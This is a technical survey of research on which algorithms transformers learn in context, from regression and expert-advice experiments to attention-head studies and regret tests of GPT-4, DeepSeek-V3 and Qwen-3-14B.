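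Predicting from four experts with fixed accuracies requires only four mistake counts and a round count, so the GRU and LSTM succeed, as we would expect from this division. This form of the expert problem does not need the kind of lookup that attention does well. Agarwal and colleagues' transformers could attend to the whole sequence, so their results do not replicate the experiment with a latent context token, but they are independent evidence that small transformers trained on prediction loss can come close to the Bayes predictor.

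However, a network can perform well without representing a task as an ideal learner would. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) trained recurrent networks on bandit problems and other tasks with hidden information. When the payouts changed over time, the networks earned nearly the best possible return, but their states did not correspond to the smallest set of beliefs that an ideal learner would need. Training the networks to also predict what comes next brought the states in one narrow layer closer to those beliefs. The GRU may therefore not store the same totals as the transformer, even though its forecasts are equally good.

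### Data made for multiplicative weights

If the training data determine the vote, training on different data should change it. Anand and colleagues tested this with the hidden-expert data, for which the Bayes predictor uses multiplicative weights. They set the noise to 20%, which gives a learning rate of $\ln 4$. All the experts tend to predict the same random bit, each with its own probability of predicting the opposite, so they often agree and are hard to tell apart at first.

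With the same architecture and training recipe, the model learned this rule in one of two seeds. Its forecasts differed from the ideal ones by an average of 0.0015 on rounds 51–200 and 0.0016 on rounds 201–500, which are beyond the training length. With the other seed, the model learned the rule only partly, and the average difference was 0.065.

The figure of 0.0015 is less impressive than it looks. With typical settings, each rival makes about 0.27 more mistakes per round than the hidden expert, so after 50 rounds its weight relative to the hidden expert's has fallen by a factor of about $4^{13.6}$, or over a hundred million. From then on, any rule that finds the best expert and assigns 80% probability to that expert's prediction would give almost the same probabilities as multiplicative weights.

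The total log loss is a better test because it includes the early rounds, when several experts are still plausible. After 500 rounds, the successful seed had a log-loss regret of 1.51, compared with 1.39 for multiplicative weights. Even if the whole difference of 0.12 arose in the first 50 rounds, the typical gap between the two forecasts in those rounds would be at most about 0.035, so the network was close to the rule throughout. The less successful seed had a regret of 21.5, which shows that the result can depend heavily on the random start. Two seeds are too few to tell whether success or partial failure is the usual result.

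Anand and colleagues then let an adversary choose each outcome after seeing the network's forecast. The network's log-loss regret rose to 47 within 500 rounds, about 34 times the bound of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for multiplicative weights.

The bound and the learning rate both equal $\ln 4$ by coincidence. The bound is $\ln n$ with $n = 4$ experts, while the learning rate is the log of the 80-to-20 odds set by the noise. Increasing the number of experts to eight would change only the bound, to $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, and lowering the noise to 10% would change only the learning rate, to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$.

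A network may match multiplicative weights closely on ordinary data and still fail against an adversary because the hidden expert normally pulls ahead so quickly. In training, one expert nearly always had an overwhelming lead by round 100, so almost no training examples required the network to divide weight between experts late in a sequence. An adversary can keep the experts' totals close for hundreds of rounds. Multiplicative weights handles this correctly because it applies the same formula to every set of totals, while the network only had to match that formula on the totals that occurred in training.

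The first network stored the same statistic as multiplicative weights, but its vote suited independent experts, including bad ones whose advice it should reverse. When one hidden expert generated the outcomes instead, the same recipe could produce multiplicative weights almost exactly, though without the worst-case guarantee that theorists value it for.

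## Which algorithm do trained transformers run?

Most research on which algorithm a trained transformer runs has used linear regression, not expert advice, because statisticians understand regression algorithms well. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, sometimes plus noise, and the network must predict the label of a new input $x$. The hidden vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples.

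### How to tell two algorithms apart

The simplest test compares predictions. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, gave a network and several textbook algorithms the same prompts and averaged the squared differences between the network's answers and each algorithm's. They also measured how the network's answer depends on the query by keeping the examples fixed, trying many queries and fitting a vector $\hat w$ to the answers. Two algorithms with the same average error can imply different vectors.

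Either test can only separate algorithms on inputs where they disagree. One step of gradient descent from zero, for instance, predicts

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

while a "debiased" step first subtracts the mean input $\bar x$ from every example:

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,\big((x_i-\bar x)\cdot x\big).$$

If the inputs come from a distribution centred on zero, $\bar x$ is small and the two predictions are nearly the same. The table shows both predictions for three points on the line $y = 2x$, with $\eta = 0.887$ and the query $x = 2$, for which the right answer is 4.

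| Example inputs | Plain step | Debiased step |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 16.6 | 2.37 |

A researcher who tests a network only on centred inputs can't tell which of the two algorithms it runs, even with more data of the same kind. If the inputs are shifted, three examples are enough to tell the algorithms apart.

Even if a network's outputs match an algorithm's on every input, the network may compute them differently. Researchers therefore also probe the network for quantities that the algorithm must compute along the way, as Anand and colleagues did for the experts' losses. A flexible probe may compute such a quantity itself instead of reading it from the network, so Akyürek and colleagues ran the same probes on a control network whose task always had the same $w$, which left it nothing to learn in context. Interventions, such as disabling a head, provide the most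 direct evidence.

### Networks that match least squares

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues started this line of work in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 20-dimensional inputs, drawing a new $w$ for every prompt. They compared it with ordinary least squares, which picks the vector with the smallest squared error on the examples and, if several fit perfectly, the shortest of them. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, where least squares reaches zero, and 0.0006 after 40.

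The network must have learned a procedure, because recalling the best match among the 32 million vectors it saw in training would give an error of about 0.2 on a new task. The result does not show which procedure it learned, since many regression algorithms would do well after 40 noiseless examples.

Akyürek and colleagues tested prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The algorithms differ most on these prompts, because many vectors fit the examples perfectly and each algorithm selects among them differently. With eight dimensions, a 16-layer network's predictions were still close to those of least squares, and much further from those of nearest-neighbour prediction or one step of gradient descent. When they added noise to the labels, the network's predictions shifted to those of ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

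The algorithm a transformer learns varies with its depth, even when the task and training recipe stay the same. On noiseless data, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and only those with eight or more matched least squares.

The probes recovered the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares vector from about layer 12. A small neural network recovered both more accurately than a linear probe did, so the transformer doesn't store them as simply as the hand-built designs do. The order makes sense, but it doesn't narrow down the algorithm much, because gradient descent and ridge regression both use the sum to compute a weight vector.

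von Oswald and colleagues had a more specific candidate, their hand-built linear attention layer for one gradient step. They trained a single layer of this kind on tasks with ten examples in ten dimensions. Its predictions and its implied weight vector almost coincided with those of the construction, and its loss was the same even on inputs larger than any in training. They then interpolated between the trained parameters and the constructed ones, after correcting for rescalings that don't affect the output. The resulting layer had the same loss too. Blending two unrelated networks usually ruins both, so this is strong evidence that training had found the construction itself.

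But a single linear layer can run few other algorithms. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) describes a later proof that the training loss in this setting is lowest when the layer performs one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix multiplies the step. With more layers, von Oswald and colleagues' trained networks did better than plain gradient descent. The layers changed the example inputs as well as the labels, which partly corrected for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

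### Faster than gradient descent

That correction mattered a great deal in deeper networks. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer softmax transformer the way Garg and colleagues did. They froze it and fitted a new read-out to each layer, so that every layer gave its own prediction. For each layer, they then found the number of steps of a known algorithm that best matched its prediction.

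One of their candidates was the iterative Newton method. Least squares needs the inverse of the matrix $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and the method improves an estimate $M$ of that inverse by repeating

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM.$$

In one dimension, $S$ is a number $s$, and the relative error $1 - sM$ becomes

$$1 - s(2M - sM^2) = (1-sM)^2.$$

Each Newton iteration squares the error, whereas each gradient descent step multiplies it by a fixed factor. If one gradient step leaves 99% of the error, and Newton's method starts from the same 99%, ten Newton iterations reduce the error to about 0.003%, the same as 1,024 gradient steps.

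Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer of the trained network corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps, which a layer performing one plain gradient step could not do.

The algorithms differed more on a harder data set, in which half of the directions in each prompt had a variance of 100 and half a variance of 1. A gradient step small enough to be stable in the high-variance directions makes little progress in the others. Even at the best fixed step size, twelve steps would remove only about a fifth of the error in the slowest direction, and Fu and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps for convergence. Their trained network still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary data. The directions were random in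 every prompt, so the network could not have stored one correction for all prompts.

Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs Newton's method specifically. Another second-order method, BFGS, showed the same steady correspondence between layers and iterations. They prove that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, although their construction uses ReLU attention without a causal mask. They also note a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can reach similar speeds by approximating the inverse implicitly. Gradient steps combined with a repeated transformation of the inputs may therefore describe these networks well, even though plain gradient descent does not.

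### What several softmax heads learn together

Deep networks are hard to read parameter by parameter. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, the 2025 analysis that found positive and negative heads, used a single softmax layer so that its authors could do exactly that. The inputs had five dimensions, each prompt had 40 examples, and the label noise had a variance of 0.1. Training ran for 500,000 steps from a random start. Afterwards, the part of each head that affects the prediction had reduced to two numbers, $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$:

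$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{\omega_h x_i\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_h x_j\cdot x}}.$$

A head trained alone had $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$, so it performed kernel regression and scaled up the result. Two heads trained together learned $\omega \approx \pm 0.13$ and $\mu \approx \pm 3.5$, with matching signs in each head. With three or four heads, the positive and negative groups of heads had the same totals as before, and sometimes there was a "dummy" head with both numbers near zero. All the multi-head layers therefore learned practically the same predictor, which was more accurate than the single head's.

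Because $\omega$ is small, the opposite heads together behave like linear attention with the mean score removed. This is very nearly the debiased gradient step, with a learning rate of $2\omega\mu \approx 0.887$. The theory in the paper puts the best rate at

$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{1 + (1+\sigma^2)\,d/n} \approx 0.879.$$

On prompts like those in training, the plain step, the debiased step and the trained layer had nearly the same error, but the layer's learned parameters put it closer to the debiased step. With these parameters, the layer predicts 2.34 for both rows of the table above (with the other four coordinates set to zero), close to the debiased step's 2.37 and far from the plain step's 16.6.

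The exponential hardly matters in this softmax layer. Replacing it with $1 + Cx$, $(1+Cx)^2$ or $1 + \tanh x$, while still dividing by the sum, again led to opposite heads after training, with effective learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01. So a head can have the formula of multiplicative weights but use it only in a range where it is practically linear.

Dividing by the sum does matter. When softmax and linear attention were both trained on prompts of 40 examples and tested on prompts of 10 to 100, softmax attention kept improving as the prompt got longer. Linear attention got worse beyond 40 examples because its parameters contain a fixed factor of 1/40.

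The layer also adapts to its training distribution. When the input coordinates were correlated in the same way in every prompt, the heads learned a matrix close to the inverse covariance, which amounts to preconditioned gradient descent. The matrix is fixed after training, so it couldn't have handled the random directions in Fu and colleagues' test. One layer is still too little for the best possible predictions, since its error stayed above that of optimally tuned ridge regression, though within a constant factor.

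### Recalling a known task or learning a new one

In most of these experiments, every prompt had a new $w$. Suppose instead that all training prompts use one of $M$ fixed vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$, equally often, and that the labels have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The Bayes predictor then uses the weighted average

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_m e^{-L_m/2\sigma^2}\,w_m}{\sum_m e^{-L_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad L_m = \sum_i (y_i - w_m\cdot x_i)^2.$$

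This is Bayesian model averaging, with the known tasks as experts and a learning rate of $1/2\sigma^2$. This predictor recognises training tasks but cannot learn new ones, because $\hat w$ is always an average of the vectors from training. Those vectors are drawn from a Gaussian, so as $M$ grows they fill the space more densely and the average approaches ridge regression, which works for any $w$. The variety of training tasks therefore determines which of the two predictors the loss favours.

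Real training can favour general learning earlier than this formula suggests. Garg and colleagues trained a network on only 10,000 distinct vectors. Without noise, one or two examples are enough to identify the right vector in such a list, whereas least squares needs 20, so recalling vectors from the list would have given a much lower training loss. On a new task, even the best of the 10,000 vectors would give an error of about 0.5, but the network's error was roughly as low as after training on unlimited vectors.

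The network had learned general regression, even though that is not the ideal predictor for its training data. A likely reason is that gradient descent finds one general procedure more easily than a table with 10,000 rows and a way to search it. Lack of space seems less likely, since the whole table has 200,000 entries and the network has 9.5 million parameters.

A network can also do without the context altogether and recall the answer to a particular input from its parameters. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, call this in-weight learning. Their model contains a memory $g$, which sees only the query, and an in-context predictor $h$, which returns a softmax-weighted average of the labels in the prompt. A gate $\alpha$ mixes them:

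$$f = \alpha\, g + (1-\alpha)\, h.$$

The memory improves each time the same input appears in training. With $C$ possible labels and $N$ appearances, its log loss exceeds the minimum by at most about $\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$. The in-context predictor can answer correctly for an input that never appeared in training, but irrelevant labels in the prompt prevent its loss from falling below a certain level.

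One of their settings has ten labels, eight examples in the prompt and almost no label noise. Ignoring smaller terms, their bounds imply that if four of the eight examples are irrelevant, memory does better once the input has appeared about 200 times. If only one is irrelevant, it takes about 1,900 appearances.

A transformer is therefore more likely to use in-context learning for rare inputs and memory for common ones. This would explain why in-context learning appears when the training data contain many rare classes, and why it can fade with further training as rare inputs become familiar.

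Training the gate is also an expert advice problem, with memory and context as the two experts and training examples as the rounds. Chan and colleagues prove that if no-regret algorithms update the gate and the memory, the whole model's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. This learning happens in the parameters during training, not in the context.

Transformers trained on synthetic data and on handwritten characters behaved as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a small language model from Google, to memorise certain data also weakened its in-context learning. The theory is less helpful when a transformer can do equally well using memory or context. In some such experiments by Chan and colleagues, in-context learning persisted, although earlier researchers had seen it fade.

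### Which heads matter in language models

Pretrained language models learn from text rather than regression problems, and researchers have found two kinds of attention head in them that seem relevant to in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Bob Smith" appeared earlier, for example, a later "Bob" leads to "Smith". A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the antonym". Adding the summed outputs of such heads to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

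Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a ten-example prompt, which hides the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

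The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. Yet the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

Earlier ablation studies, which disable heads and measure the effect, had not controlled for this correlation. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by fixing each one's output at its average, then measured the model's accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads. But when they left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving the top induction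 heads intact still reduced accuracy considerably. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

The choice of method can affect such results. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) instead sets the outputs of the most induction-like heads to zero, in models of up to a billion parameters, and compares the effect with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. Zeroing disrupts a model more, because later layers may never have received such an input in training. Yin and Steinhardt also tried zeroing and reached the same conclusions as before.

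The definition of in-context learning matters more. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the main source of the view that induction heads drive in-context learning, measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found induction heads more important than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference was less clear in the largest models.

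However, disabling most of the other heads in small attention-only models raised this measure, probably because damaging ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to improve. Accuracy on new tasks is closer to what most people mean by in-context learning, and the function-vector heads matter more for it.

This shows where the task representation is, but not how the model computes it. A head that carries a representation of "antonyms" could be passing on either the result of a learning algorithm or a label for a task the model learned during training.

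### How copying heads emerge

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, which then declined, but they never saw the reverse.

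One explanation is that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do several jobs at once, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads. But disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurt accuracy badly, which is hard to explain if the mechanism depends on induction. Removing induction heads *during* training would better test the stepping-stone idea.

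*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why induction heads appear suddenly. An induction head relies on an earlier head that copies each token to the position after it, which Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang did by hand. Lavie and colleagues studied only this copying step. They trained a single attention layer to output the previous token and asked which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a random prior over the parameters. Two numbers are enough to describe the candidate patterns, one for how strongly the layer attends to all positions equally and one for how strongly it attends to the previous position.

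With softmax, equal attention is the default, and the copying pattern is a separate valley in the landscape of possible solutions. More data make that valley deeper. At about 300 training sequences, it becomes deeper than the valley for equal attention, so the preferred pattern suddenly switches to copying and the loss drops abruptly. Physicists call this kind of change, which also occurs when water freezes, a first-order phase transition.

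Linear attention changes more smoothly. It first ignores the context, soon attends to every position equally, and then gradually shifts towards copying. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, showed the same contrast.

So although the regression heads hardly used the exponential in softmax, it can make an ability appear suddenly. But the theory varies the amount of training data, whereas the jumps in language models occur over training time. The theory also covers only half of an induction head, trained directly on copying, and does not yet explain how function-vector heads form.

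### Do language models perform gradient descent in context?

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that when transformers learn to predict sequences, in-context learning works by gradient-based optimisation of a loss that the network constructs from its context. They expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of this process. Dai and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained language models and, according to Fu and colleagues, found that models learning in context behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues argue that real language models do not learn in context this way.

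Similar behaviour is weak evidence that a trained transformer runs gradient descent, because two competent methods that learn the same task from the same examples will give many of the same answers, as the plain and debiased steps do on centred data. A convincing comparison would need prompts on which gradient descent makes a prediction that other methods don't, preferably a wrong one.

Another objection is that the gradient-descent construction needs linear attention and tokens that contain both an input and its label, while language models have neither. Two findings partly answer this. The 2025 analysis shows that pairs of softmax heads can learn a nearly linear step, and von Oswald and colleagues found that early layers can learn to combine separate tokens into the required format. But both results come from small networks trained on regression, so they suggest that gradient descent is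 possible in a language model without showing that it is likely.

The order of the examples poses a more specific problem. A gradient step on the whole prompt sums over the examples, so their order cannot affect it, but language models' answers do depend on it. The model could instead be processing the examples one at a time, as online gradient descent does. It should then fit recent examples better than early ones. Fu and colleagues found this bias in an LSTM trained on regression, but much less of it in their transformer. Language models may not behave like either network, but the prediction can be tested on them.

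Function vectors raise a different difficulty for the gradient descent hypothesis. When Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the labels in a prompt and added the function vector for the task, most models recovered most of their usual accuracy. Gradient descent would learn nothing useful from shuffled labels, so the vector must have carried the task. This result is still compatible with the hypothesis, because gradient descent also compresses its examples into a vector, $w$, and the function vector might be the counterpart of $w$. But ten pairs of antonyms cannot teach a model the antonym of an eleventh word. The model must already know the answer and can use the examples only to identify which kind of answer to give, which looks more like choosing among known tasks than fitting a new one.

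Induction heads fit either side's account. Von Oswald and colleagues describe them as a special case of gradient descent in context, and a short calculation shows why. Let each example consist of a token $x_i$ and its successor $y_i$, with orthonormal embeddings. Then $x_i\cdot x$ is 1 if $x_i$ is the current token and 0 otherwise, so one gradient step from zero predicts

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i:\,x_i = x} y_i,$$

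the summed successors of all earlier occurrences. This is both a step of gradient descent and a copying rule, and no experiment on the head's output could show that one description is right and the other wrong.

The hypothesis that trained transformers run gradient descent is well supported for single attention layers trained on linear regression, where researchers can read the learning rate off the parameters. For deeper regression networks, it is tenable only if "gradient descent" includes corrections that make it converge as fast as Newton's method. For pretrained language models, the evidence is mainly a resemblance to gradient descent. Defenders of the hypothesis have widened the term to include preconditioning, transformed inputs and updates on one example at a time, and each extension makes the hypothesis easier to maintain but harder to test.

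## Language models given expert advice

Researchers can also study a pretrained language model by testing it on a prediction game. They put the record of past rounds in the prompt, ask for the next decision and calculate the model's regret. This tests whether the model can do what multiplicative weights does, but doesn't examine its attention heads.

### GPT-4 on random and patterned losses

Park and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2024, mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, the prompt listed the past losses of every action, and the model had to give a probability for each action. The researchers told the model to use the history, without explaining how or mentioning regret. Losses ranged from 0 to 10. Some loss sequences were random, and others followed a straight line or a sine wave.

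It is hard to tell from a finite record whether regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Park and colleagues used two tests. The first counts how often the average regret per round fell from one round to the next and compares the count with what coin flips would give. In a game of 25 rounds, for example, coin flips would give 18 or more falls in 24 steps about 1% of the time. The second fits a power $t^\beta$ to the regret and checks whether $\beta$ is below 1.

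A model can pass both tests even if its regret grows linearly. For example, if regret is $5 + 0.1t$, the average per round falls at every step, and the exponent fitted over 100 rounds is well below 1. Passing the tests therefore shows that a model improved during the run, but its regret per round might still level off above zero.

GPT-4 passed the test on most of these sequences and sometimes had lower regret than FTRL. Weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, did worse. For runs of 500 rounds, Park and colleagues shortened the prompt by giving GPT-4o only each action's total loss. On one type of random loss, the fitted exponent for the growth of regret was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for FTRL. At those rates, doubling the number of rounds multiplies GPT-4o's regret by 1.8 and FTRL's by 1.5.

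### Sequences that defeated GPT-4

Good results on random losses don't prove that a model is no-regret, because the definition covers every loss sequence. Park and colleagues therefore tested the alternating sequence on which follow-the-leader has high regret. GPT-4 predicted the alternation, so its regret was low.

In a variant, the alternation stops partway through and the same action is better from then on. GPT-4's regret was negative when it was given every past loss, but far above FTRL's when it was given only the totals. Hedge would make the same decisions in both cases, because it uses only the totals. GPT-4 evidently did something else with the full record, probably looking for patterns.

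It did fail on two less predictable sequences. In one, the better action in round $t$ loses $25/t$ (capped at 10), the worse one loses between 9 and 10, and the two actions swap roles every round. After the first few rounds, the action with the lower total loss so far always incurs the large loss next. A learner that ignored the history and chose each action with probability ½ would have very little regret.

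The other sequence adapts to the model. Whichever action GPT-4 favours loses 10, and the other loses nothing. If GPT-4 gives its favourite a probability of $p_t$, it loses $10p_t$, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. The regret is therefore at least

$$\sum_t 10\left(p_t - \tfrac12\right).$$

A model that always gave 70% probability to the action it ranked highest would have a regret of at least 200 after 100 rounds. The Hedge bound for two actions and losses of this size is about 59, because a small learning rate keeps the probabilities close to ½ when the actions' total losses are close. On both sequences, neither test ruled out linear growth in the regret of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

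### Follow-the-perturbed-leader as an explanation

Park and colleagues explain GPT-4's successes with follow-the-perturbed-leader, a rule that adds noise to each expert's total and then copies the leader. Economists call the same rule quantal response and use it to model people who choose sensibly but imperfectly. A language model might learn the rule from text that such people wrote.

To test this explanation, Park and colleagues estimated a noise level for each round from GPT-4's choices, then used the fitted rule to predict GPT-4's regret on other sequences. The predictions were close where GPT-4 had done well, but wrong on the two sequences where it did poorly. They conclude that GPT-4 can imitate the rule but doesn't always do so.

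This supports the explanation only modestly, because most sensible algorithms have similar regret when one action is clearly better, and a separate noise level for every round makes the rule very flexible. Like Hedge, the rule also depends only on the totals, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 did so much better with the full record or how it anticipated the alternation.

### DeepSeek-V3 with and without notes

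In 2026, Anand and colleagues gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B, the expert advice problem with four experts and 100 rounds of yes-or-no predictions. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes and told them not to output explanations or calculations.

They used 30 sequences for each of three groups of experts:

- one clearly best expert, who was right at least 90% of the time, and three who were right 45–80% of the time;
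- four similar experts, the best of whom was right 60–70% of the time and the others 40–60%;
- one expert who was wrong over 90% of the time, one who was right 60–70% of the time and two who were close to guessing.

An abstract version of the prompt described rounds and binary outcomes. A weather version described the same sequences as forecasts of sun or rain.

In half of the runs, the model also wrote a short note after each outcome and received it in the next round. The instructions were to keep whatever would be most useful for later predictions, with no suggested format. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's average regret after 100 rounds, with the standard deviation across sequences. In the last column, the note replaced the conversation history.

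| Experts | Prompt | History only | History and note | Note only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly best | abstract | 13.9 ± 8.2 | 7.6 ± 7.0 | 9.3 ± 8.0 |
| | weather | 12.7 ± 5.9 | 7.7 ± 7.0 | 8.1 ± 6.3 |
| All similar | abstract | 8.2 ± 5.1 | 6.0 ± 5.4 | 7.9 ± 5.3 |
| | weather | 8.5 ± 5.0 | 8.7 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 5.2 |
| One reliably wrong | abstract | 17.5 ± 7.6 | 5.0 ± 10.2 | 11.3 ± 10.3 |
| | weather | 21.9 ± 7.0 | 12.5 ± 7.7 | 13.3 ± 6.9 |

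Without a note, DeepSeek-V3 learned very little from the feedback. When one expert was clearly best, the model's regret was only slightly lower than that of a simple majority vote, which would have been about 15. When one expert was reliably wrong, the model did worse than flipping a coin, which would also have had a regret of about 15.

The note helped a good deal in both cases. The standard deviations are large, but each average covers 30 sequences, so it is more precise than any single result. In the abstract version with one clearly best expert, the note lowered regret by 6.3, about three times the standard error of that difference. With a reliably wrong expert, it lowered regret by 12.5, more than five standard errors. With similar experts, adding a note to the history made no clear difference in either version.

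DeepSeek-V3 was still far from good at the task. By a rough calculation, copying whichever expert had the best record would have given a regret of only one or two when one expert was clearly best. Even with a note, some runs went much worse than others, with a standard deviation of 7.0 around an average of 7.6.

### What the notes contained

In the weather version, DeepSeek-V3 usually kept a running tally of the experts' scores without being told to. Multiplicative weights requires these totals. A typical final note gave the scores as 45, 94, 69 and 77 out of 100. When one expert was clearly best, about 60% of runs had such a tally after the first outcome and 70% by round 5.

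In the abstract version, tallies were less common when the model also had the history. Only 8 to 10 of the 30 final notes in each group were tallies, and most of the others were lists of past rounds. But with a reliably wrong expert, regret was lower in the abstract version (5.0) than in the weather version (12.5), where 23 of the 30 notes were tallies. So tallies cannot fully explain the improvement.

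Differences between the prompts may also explain part of the effect of writing notes. When the model had to write a note, the feedback message repeated the experts' predictions next to the outcome. Without notes, the message contained only the outcome, so the model had to look back for the predictions. Writing a note also gave the model a chance to compare the predictions with the outcome before the next round. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the value of the stored record.

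The runs without history are better evidence that the notes stored something useful, because no other information passed between rounds. DeepSeek-V3's average regret was lower in all six of these conditions than when it had the history but no note, though only slightly when the experts were similar. In the abstract version, it also switched mostly to tallies, which made up 21 to 27 of the 30 final notes in each group. In the weather version, about a quarter of the final notes split each expert's record into sunny and rainy days, which made the experts harder to rank.

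The notes were also often unreliable. An expert who is wrong over 90% of the time should be easy to identify after 100 rounds. Of the final notes that Anand and colleagues could parse, only 60% showed this expert as the worst.

None of the notes they examined proposed doing the opposite of what that expert advised. Reversing the advice would have led to about 5 mistakes in 100 rounds, compared with about 35 for the best expert, so the regret would have been about −30. Keeping the history lowered DeepSeek-V3's regret from 11.3 to 5.0 in the abstract version, and Anand and colleagues suggest on this basis that it may have reversed the advice without saying so. It may have done this occasionally, but a regret of 5.0 is still worse than following the best expert. It corresponds to getting about 60% of outcomes right, whereas the small network they trained on expert advice got 82% right on sequences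 of this kind.

### When notes did not help

One hundred rounds of history and notes did not fit in Qwen-3-14B's context window, so Anand and colleagues compared the model's regret when given only a note with its regret when given the full history and no note.

The note increased regret in five of the six comparisons, not all six as they write. The exception was the weather version with a reliably wrong expert, where regret was 19.3 with the note and 19.5 without it. The harm was clear in only two cases, both in the weather version, where regret rose from 13.1 to 32.0 when one expert was clearly best and from 8.6 to 12.0 when all were similar. In the abstract version, the increases were between 0.7 and 3.8, about one standard error or less, with standard deviations as high as 17.7.

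With a note as its only memory, Qwen-3-14B recorded just which experts had been right in the latest round, so each new note erased the earlier evidence. In the worst case, the model's regret was about twice that of a majority vote. These results don't show whether a note would have helped it alongside the full history, as it helped DeepSeek-V3.

A designer can also leave the record-keeping to a separate program. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that uses previously checked answers to estimate each adviser's reliability. The estimate starts at ½ for every adviser and depends on the type of question and the adviser's answer. It determines how much influence the adviser has and whether the model should ask for advice at all. This avoids the counting errors in DeepSeek-V3's notes, but the learning takes place outside the language model, which stays unchanged.

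### A tally in text and the attention heads

DeepSeek-V3 computes its tallies over many steps and stores them as text. To update a tally, it reads a score such as 1/6, compares a prediction with an outcome and writes 1/7. A recurrent network without attention could do the same, so the tallies are not evidence that DeepSeek-V3's attention heads run multiplicative weights.

The softmax formula would matter at the next step, when the model turns the tally into a prediction. An attention head might give each expert's prediction a weight that falls exponentially with that expert's mistakes. The model might instead copy the expert with the highest score, which is follow-the-leader. When one expert scores 94 out of 100 and the next best scores 77, both methods give the same answer.

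A researcher could distinguish these voting rules by editing the note. Suppose it gives expert A a score of 60 out of 100 and the other three 58 each, and only A predicts 1. Follow-the-leader predicts 1, but Hedge at $\eta = 0.1$ gives A only 29% of the weight and predicts 0, as does the log-odds rule. Changing one expert's score to 5 out of 100 would show whether the model ignores that expert or reverses the advice. Such edits could identify the voting rule quite precisely, but finding the attention heads that carry it out would require looking inside the model.

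### Newer models and models that reason

Anand and colleagues call these models "frontier LLMs", but both are well behind the current frontier, and GPT-4 is older still. Their results are weak evidence of what today's best models can do. Park and Ozdaglar wrote in July 2026 that regret minimisation was "unsolved for current LLMs", but they cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested older models.

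Preventing the models from writing out their reasoning probably matters as much as their age. DeepSeek-V3 had to work out four track records from up to 100 rounds while producing a single answer, without writing anything down. A model that can reason before each prediction could count the mistakes in text, and one with access to code could run Hedge. It would be surprising if a current model miscounted, though it might still use the counts badly.

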